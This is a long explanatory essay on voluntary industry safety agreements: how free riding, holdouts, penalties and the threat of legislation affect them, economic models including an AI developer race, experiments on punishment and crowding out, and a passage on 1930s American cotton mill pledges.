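# Whether Voluntary Industry Safety Agreements Hold Without Enforcement, and What Government Intervention Does to Them

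## What voluntary safety agreements are and what governments can do to them

A voluntary safety agreement is a promise that several firms in one industry make to take precautions the law does not require. Chemical manufacturers have promised to run their plants more carefully, DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and AI developers to test new models before release. Governments often welcome such promises, which cost the state little and can take effect before a legislature passes a law. The worry is that nobody can force a firm to keep its promise.

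Firms usually have a selfish reason to sign. If the public cannot tell one company from another, an accident at one plant damages the reputation of them all, and the law that follows will bind even the careful firms. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that codes appeared in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The management scholars King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a dispute over whether this shared interest is enough to change behaviour. Many economists expect a code without explicit penalties to fail, because each member will leave the effort to the others. Other scholars think that embarrassment in front of peers, new professional norms and the exchange of know-how can largely take the place of penalties.

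Industry Canada (1998), then the Canadian government's business department, recommended voluntary codes as cheap and flexible, but warned that they may not be enough on their own when a breach could harm health, safety or the environment.

### Telling an agreement from its neighbours

It is hard to tell from a document's name what kind of agreement it is. Industry Canada treated codes of conduct, codes of practice, guidelines and "non-regulatory agreements" as the same thing, and Terry (2022), writing on Australian law, points out that "industry code of conduct" has no settled meaning. People use it for both an association's ethical statement with no real content and rules that a parliament has imposed. It is safer to ask who promised what and who can act on a breach.

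A voluntary agreement differs from a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite alone. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) may publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The framework is a company policy, although an agreement may commit every signatory to publish one. A technical standard is a specification for a product or process. A manufacturer is free to ignore a standard for bicycle helmets, but if ten manufacturers pledge to sell only helmets that meet it, they have made an agreement. A law, unlike all of these, binds firms that never consented to it. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, says that industry-led codes apply only to businesses that sign up, and that it does not enforce them.

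Voluntary agreements are hardest to distinguish from contracts. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) surveyed more than 300 agreements that European governments had negotiated with industry. It reports a sample of seven countries in which 90% of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2% of the German ones. The Dutch made their agreements binding in two steps. The government and the trade association first signed a declaration of intent with no legal force. Each firm that chose to join then signed its own contract with the government, which civil courts could enforce.

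### Penalties that need no statute

"Without enforcement" means that no public authority can compel a firm to keep its promise or punish it just for breaking the promise. The firm can still face sanctions from other sources. A sanction is any disadvantage that someone imposes on a firm for breaking the agreement.

The most immediate pressure to comply comes from other members. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Compliance and monitoring* lists penalties that an Australian industry code might contain, including warnings, corrective advertising, fines and expulsion from the association. A trade association can also publish the names of members that fall short or, more gently, reveal their scores to a closed meeting of chief executives. Börkey and Lévêque rate peer pressure and expulsion as rather weak. One reason is that an association depends on its members' support and sells them services, so it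 is reluctant to punish them. Another is that expulsion deters only firms that value membership. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds that a firm facing punishment can leave.

Customers and insurers can do more harm to a firm outside the agreement, if they take notice. A large customer can refuse to buy from it, and an insurer could in principle charge it more or decline to cover it. Both need a way to find out which firms comply.

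Voluntary codes may also be enforceable in court. Morrison, in *When Voluntary is not really Voluntary*, argues that under Canadian contract law a firm that advertises its adherence to a code makes an offer to the public, and that a customer who relied on the offer can sue over a breach. Firms can also write a code into their supplier contracts, as the clothing chain Gap did with its labour code so that it could drop suppliers that broke it. Morrison concedes that a shopper is unlikely to sue over the price of one shirt, so the threat depends on class actions, in which many customers sue together. Safety agreements are harder to enforce this way because the people at risk are often neighbours or bystanders who bought nothing and have no contract to sue on.

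They might have a negligence claim instead. According to *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a court in Canada can treat failure to follow a relevant code as evidence of negligence, even against a company that never joined. Following the code can also help a company show that it took due care. In the United States, a firm that wins business with a promise it ignores may also violate the general ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC (1983), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, set out in its policy statement on deception. Such a case would punish the false claim but would not oblige the firm to take the precaution, and a firm that had claimed nothing would have little to fear.

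### Free riders, adverse selection and holdouts

Free riding means benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for one's own. For example, a small paint maker might keep venting solvent while its larger competitors clean up and persuade the legislature to drop a bill. Every firm gains when the industry avoids a new law, but a firm that also avoids the expense of precautions gains most. Börkey and Lévêque thought this was the main danger for agreements that cannot punish individual firms, but conceded that the evidence, which was very thin in 1998, did not support them. German industry had beaten its targets for phasing out CFCs, which destroy ozone. But substitutes cost the same and consumers were pressing for the change, so firms had hardly anything to gain by cheating, which makes the case a poor test of what happens when precautions are expensive.

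An agreement can survive free riding. King and Lenox, following the economist Mancur Olson, note that a very large firm may have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it will pay for precautions even if small firms don't.

Adverse selection is the tendency of an agreement without entry checks to attract the firms that most need its good reputation. For example, a company with a record of spills might join to reassure its neighbours. King and Lenox distinguish this from moral hazard, where a firm joins for the protection of membership and then skimps on the work. Both depend on outsiders being unable to see what members do. A common code can make members' conduct even harder to see, because firms can all point to the same document instead of responding to public pressure in different ways, some of which would have revealed what they were doing.

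The holdout problem arises when a firm outside an agreement puts competitive pressure on the firms inside it. If nine toy makers give up a cheap flammable lining and a tenth keeps it and undercuts them, the nine will soon want to leave the agreement. A holdout that competes for the same customers raises the cost of the other firms' precautions, whereas a mere free rider leaves that cost unchanged. The Government of Canada warned in its advice on codes that firms outside a code can penalise those that conform, and thought codes most likely to work among a few firms of similar size in a mature industry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 assessment of AI governance, describes the same pressure among AI laboratories, where rivals can undercut a laboratory by spending less on safety, so one laboratory's weaker standard gives the rest a reason to follow.

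A holdout is a firm that refuses to join an agreement, or that joins and openly declines to comply. The ways of not complying have quite different effects.

When a firm never signs an agreement, customers and legislators at least know that it has made no commitment. The firm may still take the precautions on its own. Lenox calls such firms "loners" and says they sometimes stay out because they think membership would damage their reputation.

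A firm that signs an agreement and secretly breaches it may do more harm than a holdout. It keeps the reputation benefits of membership, while the other members share the blame if something goes wrong and cannot respond to a breach they have not noticed. But the firm also takes on the legal risks of falsely claiming to comply.

A firm that openly withdraws stops pretending to comply. It gives up whatever protection membership offered, and its rivals learn that they now face a competitor without the same costs. They may keep to the agreement or treat the departure as permission to abandon it too. Rivals are in much the same position when a member stays on the list but announces that it will not carry out some term.

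### Five things a government can do

The mildest form of state action is to threaten a law. European governments commonly promised not to legislate as long as industry met an agreed target. The effect of such a threat seems to depend on whether industry believes it. Börkey and Lévêque compare a Dutch agreement with the chemical industry, which they judged fairly ambitious, and a German one on greenhouse gases, which critics called business as usual. Both agreements had a threat behind them, but Dutch firms had good reason to think that regulation would impose the same targets if they refused, whereas the German government was known to be anxious about burdening its industry. The threat can also come from abroad. French car makers agreed to terms on scrapped vehicles with their own government because they feared that a draft German rule would become the European one.

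It also matters which firms the threatened law would affect. Under the usual German arrangement, failure meant new legislation for the whole industry, including the firms that had done their part, so free riding made sense. Denmark instead offered firms that joined its scheme a reduced rate of carbon dioxide tax. A firm that then broke its commitments owed the full tax and had to repay what it had saved, which left it little reason to free ride.

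A government can also sponsor a pledge by convening the firms, negotiating the text and announcing the signatures, as the White House did in 2023 with leading AI companies. Sponsorship brings publicity and perhaps a logo, but no penalty for breaking the pledge unless the sponsor adds one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public commitment can give the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

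A government mandates an agreement by making its terms, or similar ones, compulsory. The Dutch authorities did this in part when they wrote each firm's pollution targets into its operating licence. A full mandate deals with both free riders and holdouts, since neither can stay outside it. Lenox objects that a full mandate also looks like ordinary regulation and probably loses the flexibility that made self-regulation attractive.

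A government can also replace an agreement with its own rules, which may leave out some of the promised precautions. The AI companies' 2023 commitments, for example, were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. If the new rules omit a precaution that a firm had promised, the firm has to decide whether to keep taking it.

Finally, a court or government can void an agreement by making it unenforceable or unlawful, or by telling firms to abandon it. An agreement can lose official favour without being voided. Wang and colleagues note that when the Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded, nobody undid the voluntary commitments that administration had obtained.

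Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is the most likely ground for voiding a safety agreement, because such an agreement can resemble a cartel. Rivals agree to do something costly or to forgo something profitable, and look for ways to punish anyone who breaks the agreement. If the precaution is to delay a product or refuse certain customers, buyers get less choice, whatever the motive. Katz (2014), in *The Ethics of Trade Association Codes of Ethics*, argues that the problem begins when an association dictates the terms on which its members compete, and discusses four cases that the FTC brought against associations. The Dutch chemical agreement shows that the concern is reasonable. It barred firms from concentrating their pollution cuts on the production lines where cuts were cheapest, on the ground that this might allow competitive price reductions. The penalties that would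 make an agreement hold are often the part most open to legal challenge. Lenox notes that rivals may not collectively boycott a firm or raise its costs, and that even fines on members can worry the authorities. Expulsion is therefore the safest penalty, but it does not deter a firm that is happy to leave.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Signing a voluntary agreement doesn't show that a company has kept it. To check, someone has to decide what counts as compliance, and many agreements make that difficult. The American chemical industry's code called for firms to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

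Meeting even an exact target shows little about an agreement's effect unless we know what would have happened without it. The German greenhouse-gas agreement implied that energy efficiency would improve by about 1.2% a year between 1987 and 2005. It had improved by 1.8% a year between 1970 and 1993 with no such agreement, so industry could have met the target without doing more than it already was. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a later review with new case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches was "often questionable".

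Comparing members with non-members does not show whether a code works, because firms that join differ from firms that do not. Members may pollute more because the code failed or because it attracted dirty firms, and they might pollute less only because the firms that chose to sign were already clean. A better test tracks the same firms before and after they join and compares their progress with that of non-members over the same years. This requires data on firms' conduct that do not come from the association. Such data exist for American chemical plants because the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a database of each plant's toxic emissions.

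Where no such record exists, researchers rely on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. A company scored zero on an indicator if the search found no adequate document, even if the company had taken the relevant steps. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, had required companies to publish anything. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, which might reflect poor security or a sensible reluctance to reveal security measures to potential thieves. Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is, since the company may publish a good policy that its engineers ignore.

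An outside inspector would help with both errors, but AI pledges have mostly lacked one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes AI laboratories that define safety, judge their own compliance and interpret the results. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines what different institutions could verify about AI models in use, rates three forms of attestation as blocked under pure self-regulation because each needs a trusted third party to make it meaningful. The paper says the rating could rise if the companies set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories of their own.

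## What models and experiments predict about holdouts and penalties

Firms would still have a reason to break an agreement even if an inspector could see exactly which firms keep it. A small example shows how strong that reason is and what it takes to outweigh it.

### Ten firms and one precaution

In a simple example, ten equal firms can each spend 10 on a precaution that is worth 3 to every firm in the industry, including the one that pays for it, because fewer accidents improve the industry's reputation. If all ten comply, each firm receives 30 in benefits, pays 10 and nets 20. If one firm stops, it still receives 27 from the other nine and pays nothing. It gains 7 by stopping, because it saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own precaution was worth to it.

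A firm gains 7 if it stops complying, no matter how many of the others comply. A firm that looks only at this year's profit will therefore not comply, and if all ten reason this way, each nets nothing.

| Firms that comply | Each complier nets | Each other firm nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | no others |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 0 | no compliers | 0 |

With three compliers, each pays 10 for benefits of 9, so members profit only when at least four comply. This threshold can hold a small group together. Suppose exactly four firms comply, and each knows that the other three would stop if it left, because they would lose money. Leaving would cut a firm's profit from 2 to zero, so each firm stays. A group of five is less stable. If one firm leaves, the remaining four still profit and keep complying, and the leaver's profit rises from 5 to 12. In a group of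 ten, nine firms could threaten to drop their precautions if the tenth cheats, but carrying out the threat would lose each of them 17, so the tenth may not believe them.

A stable group of four is a poor result for the industry, with a total net benefit of 80 compared with 200 under full compliance. The four members net 2 each and the six firms outside net 12 each, so every firm would rather be one of the six outside. The example doesn't determine which four join.

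So far, the firms outside the agreement have only been free riders. Suppose they also compete with members for customers, and each outside firm takes 1 in sales from every member. Each member of a group of four then loses 4, and the group breaks up. Membership is now profitable only in a group of six or more.

If members agree to a fine F for cheating, and a cheat pays it with probability q, the average penalty is qF, which deters a lone defector when it exceeds 7. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must exceed 14. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 70, which is seven times the cost of the precaution. But the fine applies only to members, so even one large enough to deter cheating doesn't stop a firm from refusing to join and openly collecting the same 27.

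Repeated dealings can partly replace a fine. Suppose the ten firms face the same choice every year, and all of them stop complying for good once anyone cheats. A complier earns 20 every year, while a cheat earns 27 once and nothing afterwards. Let d be what a firm would pay today for one unit of profit next year. Complying for ever is worth 20/(1 − d), which is more than 27 if d is above 7/27, or about 0.26. Most firms are more patient than that. Slower detection raises this threshold. If the others take five years to notice the cheating, the cheat earns 27 in each of those years, and d must be above about 0.76 for complying to be worth more.

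Repeated interaction does not guarantee compliance, though. A firm that expects the others to shirk does best by shirking too, so an industry can settle into permanent non-compliance. After a breach, the nine other firms would rather keep cooperating for 17 each than punish the cheat and ruin themselves in the process, and a firm that foresees this may cheat. A firm close to bankruptcy, or about to win a prize that would put it out of its rivals' reach, has little future business to lose.

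### What the threat of a law adds

A government can change these sums without making the agreement binding. Suppose a law would cost a firm 20 and has a probability of 0.4 of passing, but voluntary measures would certainly prevent it. The law's expected cost is 8, so the firm would spend up to 8 on the measures. If the probability is only 0.1, the firm would spend no more than 2. Measures that cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.1 are worth 6.

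Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, formally model this reasoning with a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature might pass a law. With a single firm, they found that some agreement always leaves both sides better off, but how much pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can but need not reach the level of abatement that is best for society. A government can thus get a firm to sign with hardly any threat of legislation, but the agreement will tend to be undemanding. That fits the contrast Börkey and Lévêque drew between the ambitious Dutch chemical agreement and the German one on greenhouse gases.

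Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), models how that probability arises. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens who want stricter rules then decide whether to pay to organise, which they must do before they can lobby against the industry. Suppose a law would be worth 12 to the citizens and a campaign would cost them 5. If firms do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If voluntary clean-up is already worth 8 to the citizens, a law would add only 4, less than the campaign would cost, so they don't organise.

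The industry then does less than the law would have required. The citizens are still better off, because a successful campaign would have left them with 7. If organising costs them 10, however, the firms need to offer only a little more than 2. In this model, firms do more voluntarily when organising costs the public less, and they should do less when a government makes a law politically impossible. As evidence, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that toxic chemical releases fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Membership is an indirect measure of the threat of a law, and states with many conservationists may also differ in other ways.

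Both models are easiest to apply to one firm, or to an industry that acts as one. With ten firms, the result depends on what would trigger the law. Suppose that if even one firm fails to comply, the law will come with probability 0.4 and cost each firm 20. A firm that defected alone would gain 7 and expect to lose 8, so it complies. At a probability of 0.1, it would expect to lose only 2, so it defects. If the government would accept nine compliers out of ten, even a threat that is certain to be carried out has no effect on the tenth firm.

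Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this problem when a government sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens a tax if the industry misses it. Their simplest example has two identical firms, each emitting 10 units and earning 100. The government wants total emissions cut from 20 to 16. If the firms miss that target, it will tax emissions at 4 per unit, and each firm will cut to 8 units and earn 64 after tax. If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each cuts to 8 and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other still emits 10 and earns 100.

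Full participation is not stable, because either firm could earn 100 instead of 96 by dropping out. It is also not stable for both to stay out, because a firm earning 64 could earn 84 by making the whole cut alone. So one firm makes the cut, the other free-rides, and the government meets its target. Dawson and Segerson show that the same pattern holds in an industry of many identical firms, where some participate and the rest do not. Leaving the whole cut to one of two firms is wasteful, because their joint profits are 184, compared with 192 before tax if they had split the cut evenly.

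This result is more hopeful than the example of ten firms suggests, because an agreement can succeed even when some firms free ride. But it depends on a tax that is certain to come and would hurt every firm. When the target is 12 units instead of 16, the firm that does all the work earns 36, the same as it would earn under the tax, and both firms staying out is also a possible outcome. The model also assumes that firms that join do their share, so it applies to firms that stay out but little to firms that sign and cheat.

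### A race between AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model centred on firms that sign a safety agreement and then cheat. Two developers race towards a product that will dominate a market. In each round, each developer either pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in most of the calculations. The two split a small revenue every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A developer that skips the precautions throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

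The main calculations assume a race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, revenue of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1 per round. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round under these settings at three levels of risk.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
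| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

With these settings, developers face a dilemma when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. At 60%, for example, both would prefer a careful race, yet each gains by being reckless whatever the other does. At 20%, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones. At 90%, recklessness is so damaging that developers tend to be careful without any intervention.

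To find out which behaviour prevails, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the other's strategy if it did better. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. They then calculate what share of the time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

Han and colleagues first model a penalty that slows unsafe developers down. Either an outside institution imposes it or a rival does, and a rival that punishes also slows itself. When punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, most developers become safe, even at low risks, where all of them would have earned more by being reckless. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in dangerous races, but it would have to know the risk in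 advance, and with a new technology it usually doesn't.

In the second version, developers can commit to safety before the race. The commitment stands only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. There are now five strategies:

- The punisher commits, keeps its word and penalises a partner that does not.
- The keeper commits and keeps its word but leaves punishment to others.
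- The cheat commits and then races unsafely.
- The open holdout refuses to commit and races unsafely.
- The loner refuses to commit but is safe anyway.

The punisher and the keeper are careful only with a partner that has also committed. They race unsafely against anyone else, so an open holdout cannot take advantage of their caution. At a risk of 60%, an open holdout earns 30.8 against everyone except the loner, while two punishers earn almost 51 each, so other developers copy the punishers. At 20%, open holdouts earn 61.6 and spread, and nobody penalises them because they never promised anything. So the agreement produces caution in the dilemma and leaves developers free to race where recklessness is harmless in the model. Han and colleagues found much the same when an institution did the punishing.

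The word "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to the decision to sign. Developers who sign face a penalty if they breach the agreement, and the paper suggests using legal contracts for this. Such an arrangement is closer to the Dutch agreements that civil courts could enforce than to a public pledge. Even in the model, some developers start to cheat when punishment hurts the punisher as much as the offender. The results therefore support letting firms choose whether to be bound, but they don't support the idea that an unenforced promise will hold.

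The claim about over-regulation is weaker, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that caused it, and society's interest is measured by the developers' payoffs alone. If a disaster also harmed bystanders, a blanket penalty at a 20% risk might be reasonable. The model's response to holdouts is also easier to apply with two developers than with ten. A developer can drop its precautions against one rival that refuses to commit, but in a larger industry it would also be dropping them against the rivals that did commit. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more players, but leave agreements among many developers to future work.

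### Will anyone pay to punish?

In all of these models, somebody has to impose the penalty. This gives firms a second chance to free ride, because the punisher bears the burden and everyone benefits from the discipline. A purely selfish firm would leave punishment to others, like the keeper in the race model.

People in laboratory experiments are less selfish than that. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) put students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost a student 0.6 tokens and brought the group 1.6, so the incentives resembled those of the ten firms. The students played ten rounds in which they could not punish anyone, and ten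 in which they could see each member's contribution and pay to reduce that member's earnings.

Without punishment, contributions declined. In groups that stayed together, just over half of the students contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, more than 80% contributed everything they had. Punishment also raised contributions when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishers had little to gain from changing someone's behavior. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), none of the 240 students met the same person twice, but 84% still paid to punish someone at least once. The students reported anger at free riders, which probably explains much of the punishment.

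The experiments were set up in ways that favored peer punishment. Everyone could see each contribution, so nobody could cheat in secret, and nobody could leave the group to escape a penalty. The result also varies by place. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities and found that in some, people also punished generous contributors and cooperation hardly improved.

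### Fines that made people less careful

Crowding out is a fall in willing cooperation caused by a penalty or a payment. The best-known example is from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for being ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

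Late pick-ups in the six centres averaged 8 per week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force and almost 19 after it ended. In the other four centres they fell gradually from 10 to about 8. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

Many people have argued that the fine turned a duty into a service for sale. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the time. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned. The contract had never specified a penalty for frequent lateness, and a cautious parent might have feared that the centre would expel the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as parents tested the limits, and why it did not fall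 when the fine ended, since parents still knew what they had learned.

Later tests of this finding have had mixed results. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), by the same researchers, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and again found that lateness rose under the fine. It rose further after the fine was removed, and the families that had been late most often at the start increased their delays the most. But in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people in an online survey, and respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Their predictions may differ from how they would actually behave.

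*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell after Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began to fine late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. There were about 159 a month in 2012 and 96 a month in 2013. The town had designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all three features, but they studied only one town and compared only two years, so it is hard to tell which features mattered or whether something else had changed.

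The threat of exclusion is at least relevant to Gneezy and Rustichini's own explanation, because it meant that parents in Asnières, unlike those in Haifa, had no reason to think the fine was the only penalty.

### A weakly enforced rule from outside

One family's lateness at the day-care centers hardly affected another, so the parents did not face a shared dilemma. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested an outside rule on people who did face one. In 1998 they recruited 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia and divided them into 14 groups of eight. In each round, every villager chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering earned money for the individual but eroded the soil and spoiled the water for everyone. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month. If everyone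 pursued only their own interest, they would all choose six and earn about a quarter as much.

For the first eight to eleven rounds, the villagers decided in private and without talking. They averaged a little over four months, more than the ideal but much less than expected of selfish players. The experimenters then let members of nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds. Members of the other five groups still could not talk, but they now faced a quota of one month. Each round, there was a one in two chance that an inspector would check one of the eight players, so each player's risk was 1 in 16. A player caught over the quota lost 100 points for each extra month.

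The expected penalty was therefore 6.25 points for each extra month. As with qF in the ten-firm example, this was too little to make a selfish player obey, but it should have reduced the selfish choice from six months to five. The effect was much larger at first, and the average dropped below two months in the first round under the quota. Then players noticed that inspections were rare and that others were ignoring the rule. Over the last three rounds the average was 4.13 months, which was not statistically different from the average before the rule.

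The groups that talked reduced their average from 4.39 to 3.53 months and kept it there. By the end they earned about 26% more than the groups under the quota.

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule crowded out concern for others. Their main evidence is a comparison of each villager's choice with the most selfish choice available, given what the rest of the group was doing. Before the quota, villagers chose on average 3.5 months less than the most selfish choice. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 1.7 months, and in four of the five groups it had almost disappeared.

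The paper's claim that the regulation left people worse off is true of the last three rounds but not of all nine rounds under the quota. In the last three, the regulated groups earned 366 points per round, compared with 403 before the quota. Fines would account for about 20 of those 37 points at the stated odds of inspection. Over all nine rounds, the groups earned more than before the quota because they did well in the early rounds. With only five regulated groups, one exception also matters a lot. That group became far more cooperative under the quota and earned 641 points per round at the end, while the other four averaged 296.

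The pattern of early compliance and gradual decline is perhaps the most robust part of the result, and it does not depend on anyone's moral feelings. The economists Jason Taylor and Peter Klein describe a similar decline in compliance with the American industrial codes of the 1930s, once firms realised how rarely the government punished violators.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

The Colombian groups under the quota had no say in it. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, tested whether it matters who chooses the rule. Groups of three played a game much like Fehr and Gächter's, in which a person gained 10 points by contributing nothing. A "severe" law fined anyone who did so 14 points, so contributing earned a person more. A "mild" law fined them only 4, so contributing nothing still earned more. Some groups had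 the law imposed on them, and others voted on it.

The severe law brought almost full contributions whether the experimenters imposed it or the group voted for it. The mild law did little when imposed, with contributions around 40% of the maximum, but groups that had voted for it contributed more than 60%. Tyran and Feld found that a successful vote made people expect others to cooperate, and that people tended to obey when they expected this.

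Groups that vote for a law may cooperate more simply because they contain more cooperative people. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman designed an experiment to rule this out. Their subjects first played a two-person game in which each player gained by cheating the other. Then they voted on whether to introduce a penalty for cheating a cooperative partner. A computer randomly determined whether the vote counted, and if it didn't, the computer picked the rule. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and were playing under the same rule, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had chosen it. The penalty increased cooperation in both cases, but its effect was about 40% larger when it came from the vote.

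A government that makes an industry's own code compulsory may therefore lose some of the compliance that came from the industry having chosen the rules itself, even if it does not change a word. The loss should matter most when enforcement is weak. Under Tyran and Feld's severe law, which carried a large penalty, compliance was almost the same whether participants had chosen the rule or had it imposed on them.

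### From students and parents to companies

None of these experiments involved companies. The players acted for themselves, and the stakes were mostly a few hours' or a day's wages. A manager who spends money to punish a cheating rival has to justify the expense to a board, and anger is a weak justification. Peer punishment of the kind Fehr and Gächter observed is therefore probably rarer among firms, unless the cheating costs them more than punishing it would. Firms that punish a rival may also violate competition law, a constraint the players in the experiments did not face.

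Crowding out through guilt should be weaker among firms as well. A company that takes precautions because they are profitable has no sense of duty for a fine to displace, although its engineers and executives may. Crowding out through information can still occur. If parents infer from a small fixed fine that nothing worse will happen, a finance department can infer the same, and a company is likely to work out the odds of an inspection faster than the Colombian villagers did. Two of the predictions depend on calculation: weak audits lose their effect, and a firm will pay about as much to avoid a law as it expects the law to cost. These apply to companies better than the predictions that depend on anger or shame.

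The voting experiments are the hardest to apply to industry codes, because Tyran and Feld, like Dal Bó and his co-authors, fixed the content of the rule in advance and asked people only to accept or reject it. Companies that draft their own code resemble a group that votes for its own rule, and they may trust one another more as a result. But they also decide how much the code demands, so they can achieve high compliance by requiring very little.

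## American cotton mills from voluntary pledge to annulled code, 1930 to 1935

Within five years, American cotton mills made a voluntary agreement, persuaded the federal government to turn a stricter version into law, and saw the Supreme Court strike that law down. The case allows a comparison of a voluntary agreement with a legal mandate in one industry, but the comparison is imperfect because the Great Depression was changing prices, jobs and politics at the same time.

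The cotton mills' agreement covered labour and output, not safety. The mills wanted to make less cloth and sell it at higher prices. Each member gained when the others complied, because prices rose, but higher prices also made cheating more tempting. Safety promises, such as guarding a plant or testing a product, don't usually raise prices. Cheating was also easier to spot than most safety lapses, because outsiders could see a mill's lights when it ran at night. The case is therefore good evidence about holdouts and penalties, but weak evidence about whether firms take care when outsiders cannot see what they do.

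### The plan to end women's night work

American mills expanded during the First World War and afterwards had more machines than they could keep busy. Best (1933) explained in *Hours, Earnings, and Employment in Cotton Mills*, a report for the federal Women's Bureau, that the industry was also moving from New England to the South, where taxes and wages were lower and mills ran longer hours. In 1927 a trade magazine published the weekly hours of mills that had moved, including one that went from 48 hours in the North to 110 in the South. By 1930, 64% of southern mills reported using night shifts, according to Storrs (1998) in *Gender and the Development of the Regulatory State*.

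A night shift made sense for each mill because it spread the cost of the machinery over more cloth. But when many mills ran one, they produced more than they could sell and undercut one another. The Cotton-Textile Institute, a trade association founded in 1926, wanted to stop this. Mills had already limited day shifts to 55 hours a week and night shifts to 50, according to *America's Cotton Industry* (1930), an article in the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper. In late 1930 the Institute proposed that they also stop employing women and minors at night. The proposal covered women and anyone under 18 between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to *Labor and Textiles*, a pro-union book of the time by Dunn and Hardy.

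Keeping women off the night shift was a roundabout way to reduce output. Storrs explains that men's jobs in a mill depended on jobs that women had always done, and that replacing the women with men would be expensive. A mill without women at night might therefore have to close at night. The Institute could have asked for a direct limit on production, but rivals who agree to restrict output risk antitrust prosecution. Its leaders hoped that a humanitarian measure would appeal to the public and keep the Justice Department away.

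Samuel Lamport, a textile businessman who supported the plan, said it would join humanity with good economics, according to JTA's *Samuel Lamport Backs Cotton Industry Fight on Evils*. Dunn and Hardy did not believe the owners' motives were humane. They agreed that night work was bad for workers, who slept poorly and had more accidents, but thought the owners wanted to control production and prevent legislation. Without a law, they thought, the mills could bring women and children back to the night shift as soon as business improved.

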